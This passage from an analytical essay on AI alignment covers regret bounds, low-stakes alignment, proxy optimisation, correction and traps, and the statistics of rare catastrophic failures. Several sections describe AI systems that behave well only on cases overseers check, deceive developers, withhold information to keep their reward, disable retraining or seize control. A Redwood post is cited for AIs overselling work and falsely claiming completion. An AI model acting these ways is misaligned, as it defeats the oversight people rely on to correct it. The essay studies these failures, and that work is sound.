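For 2²⁰ candidates and 10,000 rounds, this is about 263. If the best candidate makes 100 errors, the keeper expects to make at most about 363. The excess grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, from 2.6% of rounds here to about 0.26% over a million rounds. (*Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) has a slightly looser bound for a variant of halving, which comes to about 283 for the same numbers.)

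*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) explains that bounds of this kind hold for every sequence of losses, assuming only that the size of each loss is limited. In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than a multiple of √(*T* log *N*). An adversary may choose the cases, as long as he can't see which candidate the keeper has just drawn.

If one error can lose up to *M* instead of 1, the bound grows by a factor of *M*, and the bound in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) scales the same way. With the ambulance's loss of 1,000, the guaranteed limit on the keeper's excess loss over 10,000 days rises from 263 to 263,000. Following the original sign, which loses 1.22 a day on average, would have lost him about 12,200, so the guarantee allows him to do far worse by learning than by leaving the sign alone. The limit would fall below 1 a day only after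 about 6.9 million days, or 19,000 years.

And if the first ambulance mistake closes the park for good, there are no later days over which to average the loss.

### Low stakes

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used this kind of bound to split the alignment problem in two. *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only care about the system's average performance over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people.

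He makes this precise with three quantities. Let *T* be the number of decisions. For each decision, compare the expected value of the future after two different outputs, assuming that the system behaves perfectly from then on, and let ρ be the largest such difference. Let *k* be the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from what it has done. The goal is for the total value to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than some fixed multiple of

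ρ*k*√*T*.

Suppose a shop's chatbot makes a million decisions with at most £1 at stake in each, and take the fixed multiple to be 1. If it learns after every decision, the shortfall is at most £1,000. If it learns only after every thousand decisions, the bound rises to £1 million. That is the most it could lose anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. Delay is therefore as bad as high stakes, and a system that makes many decisions at once can do a lot of damage before anyone retrains it.

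ρ includes everything that follows from a decision, however long it takes to show. A single command that disables the retraining process would have a huge ρ even if nothing visible happened that day.

When the stakes are low, developers don't have to anticipate tricky cases. The system may behave badly for a while when its inputs change, but the developers train it on the new cases, and it does little total harm while it adapts. This partly answers Arvan's rule about telling the truth until a certain date. If a model in a shop starts lying on that date and somebody notices, the shop loses a few days' sales. But Arvan's model waits to lie until it has power over humanity, when the stakes are no longer low.

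Christiano acknowledges gaps in his argument. The standard proof works only for mathematically simple (convex) problems, which excludes neural networks, although he expected a similar result to hold for them in practice. The proof also assumes that somebody can calculate how much each output is worth, even though the consequences may take years to appear. He also doesn't think low stakes are enough to make a world safe. If every big change needs thousands of small steps, a takeover can't happen overnight, but things can still get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand.

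### Replacing the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a different model to compare an agent whose objective stays fixed with one whose objective people keep changing. In the model, people care about *L* attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent's proxy objective includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*.

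Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero, and that the service starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. If the agent raises revenue and engagement equally, and takes the resources equally from the other two, we get:

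| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy improves the service at first, but after the second row it makes the service worse. By the last row, the service is worse than it was at the start.

Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could still trade a little of that attribute for something in the proxy. Their second theorem applies to any level of true value, however low. The agent eventually takes the world below that level if every direction of change eventually leads to a world that is either impossible or below the level, and if some attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough.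 This is because one of the worlds at or above the level has the highest proxy score, and the agent can beat that score by giving up more of the omitted attribute. Any world with a higher score must be below the level.

The philosopher Sven Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that this second theorem is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it needs some attribute that can fall very low. If the service starts with all four quantities at 3, its true value is 12, and the agent that drives two of them to zero still raises it to 14.1. The theorem is too strong because its condition excludes any measure of value with a floor, although a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

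He replaces it with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute outside the proxy is now above its minimum, and every possible world where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present one. In the table, the service starts at 17.6 and can reach at most about 17.3 without any diversity, so the condition holds and the proxy must eventually make things worse than they were at the start. The condition seems to describe many real cases fairly. But like the original theorems, the result doesn't establish how soon the damage comes.

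Even if people can check the world at regular intervals and change the proxy, the worst case is still bad, because an agent could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the next check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the best policy against such an agent is to switch it off immediately. They therefore add the assumption that the agent wastes nothing and takes resources from one attribute only when it spends them on another.

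With this assumption, people can choose proxies that work. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is how much value people gain from a little more of it, relative to the resources it uses up. In the example, it is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level, so scarcer attributes have higher sensitivity. People should put the attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy. At the start these are revenue and engagement, and as long as the agent makes only small changes, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the agent should stop.

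The catch is in "small changes". If the agent can get from the first row to the last between two inspections, people find a service that is already worse than it was. The guarantee needs the agent's speed, multiplied by the time between inspections, to be small enough that the current proxy stays valid. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this as a requirement that the robot not change the world too quickly for people to react. They add that people must remain able to change the proxy at all. (The information bound of Marklund and colleagues also applied to an objective that nobody updates.)

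Neth doubts this remedy too. To choose the right attributes, people have to measure the sensitivity of every attribute, including the ones they left out of the proxy because they were hard to measure. If they could do that, he asks, why would they need proxies? He prefers a more modest procedure he calls "chill optimization", in which people use the best available proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and try to construct a better one. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be difficult if the harm comes late, or if something else, such as a natural disaster, is making things worse at the same time.

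### Contracts that nobody can finish

People manage many of their dealings with each other in roughly this way. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with a contract. A farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but neither side means that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that complete contracts are routinely impossible. People can't think of every contingency, writing down the ones they think of costs money, and a court may be unable to verify what happened.

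Sometimes people even prefer an incomplete contract. If they expect to know more next year, they may leave a question open and plan to renegotiate, or let a court settle it if it comes up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI developers face the same choice between writing a fuller reward function now and waiting until they know more. They call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", a claim about as strong as the pessimist's first premise. But they conclude that developers should learn to design incomplete objectives well. They point out that human contracts depend on a lot of outside structure, such as law and custom, to fill their gaps, and they want AI systems that can draw on it too.

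Renegotiation works badly if one side controls what the other side knows. A party who knows about a gap in a contract may say nothing, because raising it would give away useful information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a robot that expects people to rewrite its reward might likewise withhold information to keep its current reward.

In *The Specification Trap*, a preprint first posted in December 2025, Austin Spizzirri (2026) argues that specifications fail because they are fixed, meaning that they no longer update from the process they govern. He gives three reasons for thinking that a fixed specification will go wrong. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to value. Values such as liberty and equality conflict, and there is no common scale for weighing them. And AI systems change the world in ways that change what the words in the specification mean.

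His best example of the last point is consent. Developers train an assistant to get people's consent before it does anything important. As the assistant becomes part of their lives and gets good at building rapport, people begin to agree to things they would otherwise refuse. It still gets explicit approval every time, but when the developers wrote the rule, nobody had to distinguish explicit approval from approval free of manipulation. This is another example of Waismann's open texture, except that here the system itself produces the strange case.

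The example shows a limit of the regret bounds. They compare the learner with the best candidate on the list, and if no candidate distinguishes the two kinds of consent, even the best one may be bad. More feedback in the old terms won't add the missing candidate.

Spizzirri also argues that periodic retraining does not solve the problem, because each new version is fixed until the next, and a system optimises against it in the meantime. He wants systems whose values, and the concepts behind them, develop continuously through interaction with people. But the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme are also fixed between inspections, and the scheme still guarantees improvement as long as the world doesn't change too much between them. Whether periodic updates are enough depends on how much harm a system can do before the next one, and a specification that changes once a month may be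 adequate for a slow system. People can also change their concepts at an update. Once somebody has described manipulated consent, a developer can write it into the next version of the rules.

He partly agrees, since he thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside. But he worries about autonomous systems that learn to exploit the gap faster than people can update the specifications. This claim about speed may turn out to be true. He also acknowledges that, under his own proposal, values that develop freely might diverge from human ones without anyone noticing.

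### What correction needs

In the halving example, the council promptly and truthfully tells the keeper the right answer after every case, and the keeper can continue after a mistake. Real overseers may not be able to provide any of these conditions.

First, people have to see the errors. Suppose the council checks only one case in a hundred, at random, and the keeper learns only from those. The council will still catch at most twenty mistakes, but the expected total can be as high as 20 × 100 = 2,000. That may be acceptable when the mistakes are about prams. But if the system can tell which cases people will check, it can behave perfectly in those and badly in all the others, so there is no longer a limit on the number of mistakes.

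*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes less dramatic behaviour with a similar effect. It reports that current AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems or fail to mention them, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. The author sees this mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, which are also the hardest for people to check, so an important error may go into the next round of training as a success. The post is based on one researcher's experience, and he acknowledges that many people, especially at AI companies, think current systems are well aligned.

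Second, people have to see the errors in time. If feedback arrives *k* cases late, an adversary can send the same awkward vehicle *k* times before the keeper learns anything from it. The keeper can limit the damage by rotating through *k* separate copies of the halving algorithm, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn, but can still make up to 20*k* mistakes. For an AI system that makes a million decisions a day and learns overnight, the limit is 20 million mistakes.

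Waymo's mistake on the flooded road was well suited to correction because a car in a flood is hard to miss and the company could restrict the whole fleet while it worked on a remedy. Luckily, the car was also empty.

Third, people have to be able to repair the damage, or at least survive it and carry on. The system also must not have misled the people who judge it. A single false verdict is enough to make the halving keeper strike out the right candidate. With Hedge, one false verdict only reduces a candidate's weight, but if the verdicts are consistently wrong in one direction, Hedge will learn to satisfy the mistaken judges. In the case of manipulated consent, the person who would have to complain has come to trust the assistant too much.

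A pessimist may reply that these requirements just move the problem. Somebody has to define what counts as an error, how often to check and when to stop, and those definitions form another specification with its own failure worlds. Spizzirri raises this objection to his own proposal and says that whether oversight can stay open to revision is an unresolved design problem.

The correcting process also needs a specification, but usually a simpler one. The councillors who can't write a good sign can still recognise that turning away an ambulance was a mistake. Neth's procedure needs only a judgement about whether things are getting worse. If it stops the agent unnecessarily, people lose some of the agent's usefulness but can restart it. Designers can therefore make a stopping rule much more cautious than would be practical for the original objective.

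Correction also works less well when the two specifications fail in the same worlds. If a system goes wrong in one case in a hundred, and its overseers independently miss one error in a hundred, then only one case in ten thousand goes wrong unnoticed. But if the system has learned to make precisely the errors its overseers miss, close to one case in a hundred goes wrong unnoticed, because the overseers catch almost none of the errors.

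### Traps

Some mistakes can't be corrected because they lead to a *trap*, a state from which no later action can recover what was lost. The usual theory of *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, often assumes there are no traps, so the agent can always get back to where it was.

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter examined what happens without that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). They considered agents that are *asymptotically optimal* in every computable environment, meaning that their choices eventually become as good as those of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Given an assumption about the true environment, they proved that such an agent will with probability 1 end up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that nothing it does matters any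 more.

The reason is that the agent has to try everything. In some environment, the button that it has never pressed leads to the best reward of all, so it can't leave any button alone for ever. Suppose it presses an untested button with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, starting from step 2. The chance that it hasn't pressed the button by step *T* is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/*T*) = 1/*T*,

which shrinks to zero. If the button is a trap, the agent is certain to fall into it sooner or later. With the more cautious probability 1/*t*², the chance that it never presses the button is exactly one half. It may then survive, but it may also never find the reward, so it isn't optimal in every environment.

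The problem comes from requiring good results in every possible world, as it did with the no-free-lunch theorems. People don't drink unlabelled liquids to find out whether one of them is a wonderful medicine. They ask someone who knows, and accept doing slightly worse in the strange worlds where drinking would have helped.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose a similar agent that lets a mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot from watching. It comes to perform at least about as well as the mentor. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, proved a regret bound for another such agent in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Her agent can let an adviser choose an action, and needs to do so only occasionally. The environment may contain traps, but the adviser must know enough to avoid them and must have some minimum chance of choosing the best action. The theorem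 covers only finite sets of states, actions and possible environments.

Both results depend on an adviser who already knows where the traps are, or at least how to avoid them. An experienced nurse can fill that role for a machine that works in a hospital. It is less clear who could fill it for a system that does things no person has ever done, since the adviser might not recognize the traps either.

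### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on a trap of this kind. In *AGI Ruin*, which is on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He thinks nearly all the danger comes from having to succeed on that try. With unlimited retries, he writes, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were any good. So his argument is mainly about the fourth premise, that nobody can correct the failure in time.

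He grants that people can learn a good deal from weaker systems but doubts that it will be enough. Some problems may not appear until a system is already dangerous. His main example is a system that behaves well to deceive its developers. If we know nothing about when this problem will appear relative to the others and guess that it comes in the middle, about half of the problems of superintelligence will show up only after it. Other problems, such as a real opportunity to get rid of the programmers, may by their nature first arise when failure is fatal. He also expects the time for experiments to be short, because other developers will reach the same level within a couple of years.

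Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get the first critical attempt right, but disagrees that they can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, and he thinks Yudkowsky conflates the two claims. He argues that researchers can study small-scale versions of the failures they fear and find out by trial and error what works. He worries more about institutions, because nothing forces developers to solve the problem before going ahead or clearly shows them which small-scale failures are relevant.

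Aircraft makers also have to get the first passenger flight right, and they can because wind tunnels and test flights resemble it closely enough. The dispute is therefore about how closely tests on weaker systems resemble the critical case. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, people are roughly in the position of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designers, who inspect after every small step. If capabilities increase suddenly, or if a system behaves differently once it could win, people may learn little from the earlier steps.

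Redwood Research's findings fit parts of both views. AI systems that make sloppy work look good show a mild form of the deception that Yudkowsky expected from much more advanced ones, and it has appeared early enough for people to study it and test remedies. But developers have had many low-stakes chances to correct it, and Redwood reports that it is still common. The mild form may also have different causes from strategic deception, so training that removes careless exaggeration might not remove a careful plan to deceive.

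Developers can also correct mistakes before release. Suppose a developer finds in internal tests that a new model doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, and postpones the release. The mistake delays the product, but the developer has noticed the departure from what it wanted while it can still do something about it. This is the kind of learning Christiano has in mind.

But it works only if the model shows the problem during the tests. A model that stayed within its limits during testing and exceeded them later would give the developer no reason to hold it back. The tests also require running the model inside the company. For a system as dangerous as the one Yudkowsky describes, the first critical try could be an internal test, and deciding whether to release the model publicly would come too late.

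## Rare worlds with very large losses

Correcting mistakes afterwards isn't enough when even one would be unacceptable. People have to decide in advance how much effort to put into guarding against a failure that will probably never happen. We assume for now that nobody is trying to cause the failure, so whether it happens is a matter of chance.

The simplest approach is to multiply the loss by its probability. At the park gate, this made the ambulance account for 1 of the average daily loss of 1.22. If the ambulance came one day in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would account for 0.001, and prams would deserve more of the council's attention. But the daily probability is only part of the calculation, because the keeper works many days and other parks have keepers too.

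### Many days and many copies

If a failure has probability *p* on each occasion, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent occasions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the ambulance, this chance is 31% over a year and 97% over ten years. Ignoring ambulances is therefore reasonable for someone who fills in for one afternoon, but not for a keeper who stays for a decade.

The same calculation explains why the limit for a critical system on a civil airliner is as strict as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying about nine hours a day for thirty years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure. They think the limit is reasonable because the system is probably one of many on the aircraft that have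 to be this safe.

It also matters whether copies fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 towns each have a park keeper who wrongly turns away an ambulance on one day in a thousand. If the keepers err independently, there is about one failure a day, and the chance of more than ten on the same day is about one in a hundred million. Now suppose the towns instead use copies of one program that recognises ambulances by their white paint. On the day the ambulance service repaints its fleet green, every gate stays shut. If something like this happens on one day in a thousand, the average is still one failure a day, but the failures come a thousand at a time. A driver turned away from one park then can't use another instead. The councils also get no warning, whereas with separate keepers they could read about the first failure and change their own signs.

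Engineers often protect a system with backups. This works well for parts that wear out, because they rarely wear out at the same moment, but backup versions of a program can fail together. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers three separately written versions of a program that vote on each answer. Each version runs once a second and is wrong on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two are wrong together within an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without that assumption, the chance could be as high as about 1%.

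Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In their experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version gets an input wrong, the next is more likely to get it wrong too. If one copy of an AI model checks another, it may miss the same errors that the other makes, because the two are not even separate versions.

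### One failure in a billion decisions

Yao argues that society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from high-impact AI systems. He calculates that a system with that error rate making 1,000 decisions a second would still fail catastrophically about every 11.6 days.

The arithmetic is right if every error is a catastrophe, but Yao defines an error as any output that does more than zero harm, and a catastrophe as one whose harm exceeds a critical threshold. A spam filter that handled 1,000 messages a second with his error rate would misplace about 31 messages a year, which would be excellent performance for a spam filter.

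How low the error rate must be therefore depends on how many errors turn into catastrophes. At 1,000 decisions a second, a system makes about 32 billion decisions a year. Suppose people will accept one catastrophe in 1,000 years.

| Share of errors that are catastrophic | Catastrophes at one error in a billion | Error rate that gives one catastrophe in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31 or 32 a year | 1 in 32 trillion |
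| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32 years | 1 in 32 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 32,000 years | 1 in 32 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 32 million years | 1 in 32,000 |

Yao's figure is much too lax for the first row of the table and much too strict for the last. Systems near the top act directly on something dangerous, with no person or safeguard to stop a wrong output. Butler and Finelli consider flight software that runs ten times a second and must have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. It can fail on only about one input in 360 trillion, which is 360,000 times stricter than Yao's standard. A system that drafts letters for people to check before sending is much nearer the bottom.

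Yao has a better rule earlier in his paper, which he takes from risk analysis. If *F* is how often an accident may happen and *N* is the number of people it kills, the rule is

*F* × *N*^α ≤ *k*,

where *k* and α express what society will accept, and α is at least 1. If α is 1, an accident that kills a hundred times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer, and if α is 2, it has to be ten thousand times rarer. This gives each size of accident its own limit, so there is no reason to apply a single limit to every error.

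He then argues that the damage a system can do grows without limit as it becomes more capable, so the permitted error rate falls towards zero. But the permitted rate for any particular system is still above zero. The proof also assumes that a given error rate always leads to the same risk of catastrophe, although a second system that catches dangerous errors would lower that risk.

### Why testing cannot show it

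Some systems need a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The obvious way to check whether a system meets this rate is to run it and wait.

The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So if testers see no failures in *n* trials, they can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, they need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with a single copy, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

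Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to test whether fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the trend could speed this up. In one program, the first bug caused a failure on 98% of inputs and the sixth on fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard for a ten-hour flight, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to show up. The bugs that reduce reliability most appear first, so the remaining ones are hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault.

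They also work out what a long record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 good hours of testing, the chance of another 1,000 good hours is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Being much more confident than this requires good reasons from outside the test. A developer's reputation helps less than one might expect, because by a similar calculation, a method that has produced ten excellent programs out of ten has an 11/12 chance of producing another.

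Yao's own standard is much easier to test, because he sets it per decision. At 1,000 decisions a second, a system makes 3 billion decisions in 35 days. But somebody has to judge whether each one was right, and if each check took a minute, one person would need about 5,700 years of work without a break. The decisions also have to be independent and typical of those the system will face in use.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars do have fatal crashes, showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it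 exists, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than for human drivers.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one poster asks why the fleet should be limited to 100 cars. A hundred thousand cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, could cover 8.8 billion miles in about 14 years. This is a fair point, and Waymo's cars had driven almost 275 million miles by the middle of 2026. But a larger fleet also has more accidents while it collects the evidence. If the true failure rate is one in a billion hours, 3 billion hours of operation will produce three failures on average. People may accept this for cars, but nobody can collect evidence this way about a failure that would kill everyone,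 because nobody would be left to use it.

Very reliable systems may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges, which reportedly kept within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that even if designers achieved such reliability, they would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

### What engineers can do instead

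Butler and Finelli see only two choices. People can lower the requirement to a level they can test, or give up measuring it by experiment. They write that "neither option is very appealing". The second choice leaves people with arguments from the design itself, including mathematical proof. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that such a proof is feasible only if the designers have planned for it from the start. But a proof is about a written description of the system and its surroundings, so it doesn't cover failures in worlds the description leaves out, as Littlewood and Strigini also warn.

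Engineers prefer to design systems so that no single complicated program has to be that reliable. Guidance for British nuclear plants told them never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose a reactor enters a dangerous state once in a hundred years, and a separate shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, the reactor will enter a dangerous state and fail to shut down about once in a million years. Engineers can test the shutdown system separately, and 30,000 successful trials are enough to support its assumed failure rate. The shutdown system also has a much simpler job than the system that runs the plant, so engineers have a better chance of understanding it.

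The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and the failures of the three programs that voted were not. Similarly, an earthquake that damages the reactor could also damage the shutdown system. For an AI system, the equivalent of an independent shutdown system is a safeguard that shares as little as possible with the model, such as a fixed limit on how much money the model can move in a day.

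Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with regulations that officials plan from the start to revise as they learn more. They admit that some uncertainty will remain even then. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a useful claim about dependability must be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under every condition.

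Engineers can also be wrong about their own reasoning. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that engineers can rarely be certain a safety claim is true. If an engineer is 99% sure that a system's chance of failure is below one in a billion, but can say nothing about that chance if she is wrong, the overall chance of failure could be as high as about 1%. To claim an overall chance near one in a billion, she would need her doubt about her own argument to be about that small too.

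### Choosing a rule

People often have to make decisions using a probability they don't fully trust. Suppose a water company wants software to work the gates of a reservoir and tells it to keep as much water as possible for the summer, which is what the company wants in an ordinary year. In a freak storm, the software would hold the water back for too long and damage the dam. The company's best estimate is that such a storm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. The company can use the software alone, add a mechanical overflow, or pay staff to work the gates by hand. The losses are illustrative.

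| Option | Loss in an ordinary year | Loss in a year with the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 10,000 |
| Software with an overflow | 5 | 1,000 |
| Staff | 40 | 40 |

If the company minimises its *expected loss*, it uses the software alone. The expected losses are 1 for the software alone, 5.1 with the overflow and 40 for the staff.

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. Under this rule, the company pays the staff and never loses more than 40.

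The company could instead *cap the probability of failure*, where failure means, say, a loss above 500. With a cap of 1 in 1,000 a year, all three options are acceptable and the software alone is the cheapest. With a cap of 1 in 100,000, only the staff are acceptable. Like the high-probability guarantees at the park gate, this rule doesn't limit how large the rarest losses can be, so a company with the 1 in 1,000 cap would still use the software alone if the storm cost 10 million. The rule Yao borrowed from risk analysis avoids this by setting a stricter cap for worse accidents.

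*Distributionally robust optimisation* lies between expected loss and maximin. The company takes its best estimate as a reference distribution P and chooses a radius. For each option, it finds the highest expected loss under any distribution Q whose KL divergence to P is at most that radius. It then picks the option with the smallest such loss.

With a radius of 1 nat, the probability of the storm can rise from 0.01% to about 16%, because

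0.155 × ln(0.155/0.0001) + 0.845 × ln(0.845/0.9999) ≈ 1.14 − 0.14 = 1.

That is more than a thousand times the original estimate. The table gives the results for several radii.

| Radius (nats) | Highest probability of the storm | Software alone | With an overflow | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | **1** | 5.1 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 0.08% | 8.2 | **5.8** | 40 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 226 | **27** | 40 |
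| 1 | 16% | 1,555 | 160 | **40** |
| 9.21 or more | 100% | 10,000 | 1,000 | **40** |

With a radius of zero, the rule is expected loss. At 9.21 nats, the natural logarithm of 10,000, it can treat the storm as certain and gives the same answer as maximin. In between, the company installs the overflow, which neither expected loss nor maximin would have chosen. But no radius is large enough to raise the probability of a world that has zero probability in the reference distribution, and that includes any world nobody thought of.

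The rule doesn't tell the company which radius to choose, and a radius of 1 nat may sound modest to someone who hasn't worked out what it allows. Weather records can help with the choice. If the company has a hundred years of records without such a storm, the 3/*n* formula gives an upper bound of about 3% on the yearly chance of one, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.14 nats and favours the overflow. With only thirty years of records, the bound is 10%, which favours the staff. This method works only if the weather stays much the same. A developer with a new kind of AI system may have no comparable record.

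### When the worst case should decide

The main objection to maximin is that the choice depends entirely on the worst outcome, however unlikely it is. If the storm had a probability of one in a trillion, the company would still have to pay the staff 40 a year to avoid it. Maximin also can't choose between the three options once somebody adds a meteorite that would destroy the dam whoever was working the gates, because all three then have the same worst outcome. To get an answer, the company has to leave the meteorite out. If it does so because meteorites are too unlikely to worry about, it is using probabilities after all.

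The usual reply is that some losses are irreversible. Expected loss seems a sensible guide when the company makes many similar decisions, because gains in good years can offset losses in bad ones. But a dam burst that drowns the town is a trap, meaning that no later decision can undo it, and the money saved in earlier years cannot compensate the people who died.

This is a good reason to take the storm seriously, but it doesn't require maximin. Someone who wants to minimize expected loss can answer that the company put the wrong number in the table. If the loss includes everything the town would have gone on to do, it may be 10 million instead of 10,000. The software alone then has an expected loss of 1,000 a year, and the company should install the overflow as long as it would still limit the damage to 1,000.

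Yao writes that when a single failure could be existential, average-case analysis becomes "a dangerous comfort". He compares this with Quicksort, a sorting method that people happily use because it is fast on most lists and slow on only a few. An expected loss includes rare disasters at their full size, so it doesn't offer the same comfort. It becomes dangerous when someone leaves those disasters out or is too confident that they are rare.

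The case for the worst-case rule is strongest when nobody can reasonably estimate the probability or the loss, and the safer option has only minor drawbacks. If an overflow costs 5 a year, the company needn't spend long arguing about whether the storm is a 1-in-10,000 or a 1-in-1,000 event. It should spend much longer on the question if the only safe option is to drain the reservoir, because leaving the town without water can also kill people.

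## Worlds selected by an optimiser or an opponent

A weak dam doesn't make a freak storm more likely, so a water company can use weather records to estimate its risk. But a system that searches for high scores may find a weakness in its objective because exploiting it raises the score, and a person who wants the system to misbehave will look for one. In either case, the rate at which a failure happens by chance may be a very poor guide to how often it will happen.

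### Picking the best of many

Suppose one program proposes random plans for a reservoir, and another scores each plan by how much water it keeps. One plan in a million never opens the gates, so it gets the highest score but would burst the dam.

A company that uses the first plan it gets has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. If it instead uses the highest-scoring of *n* independent plans (*best-of-n sampling*), and any disastrous plan outscores every safe one, the chance is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

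| Plans compared | Chance of the plan that bursts the dam | KL divergence, at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 12.8 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 15.1 |

The same formula gave the chance of at least one failure over many days, but here the consequence is much worse. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million risk every day for a million days can expect about one disaster and 999,999 ordinary days. The company that compares a million plans carries out only one, and that plan will probably burst the dam.

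The last column measures how far the selection has moved from the plans that the first program normally proposes. To calculate it, let *u* be the share of plans that score below a given plan. For a single random plan, every value of *u* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of *n*, the other *n* − 1 plans must all score lower, so the probability density at *u* is *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density, and since the average of ln *u* for the best of *n* is −1/*n*, it comes to

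ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

This is an upper limit, because the divergence is smaller if some plans have equal scores. Going from a thousand plans to a million raises the limit by only 6.9 nats but multiplies the chance of disaster by more than 600.

Best-of-n sampling is simple, but more elaborate methods may not get much higher scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n sampling comes close to the highest reward any method could achieve with the same divergence.

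Searching makes a failure more likely if the proxy ranks it near the top, and less likely otherwise. If the bad plan had the median score, picking the highest-scoring of 20 random plans would select it about 26,000 times less often than picking one plan at random. A short list of the failure worlds that the proxy ranks near the top is therefore more informative than a long list of failure worlds.

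### A high score for the worst state

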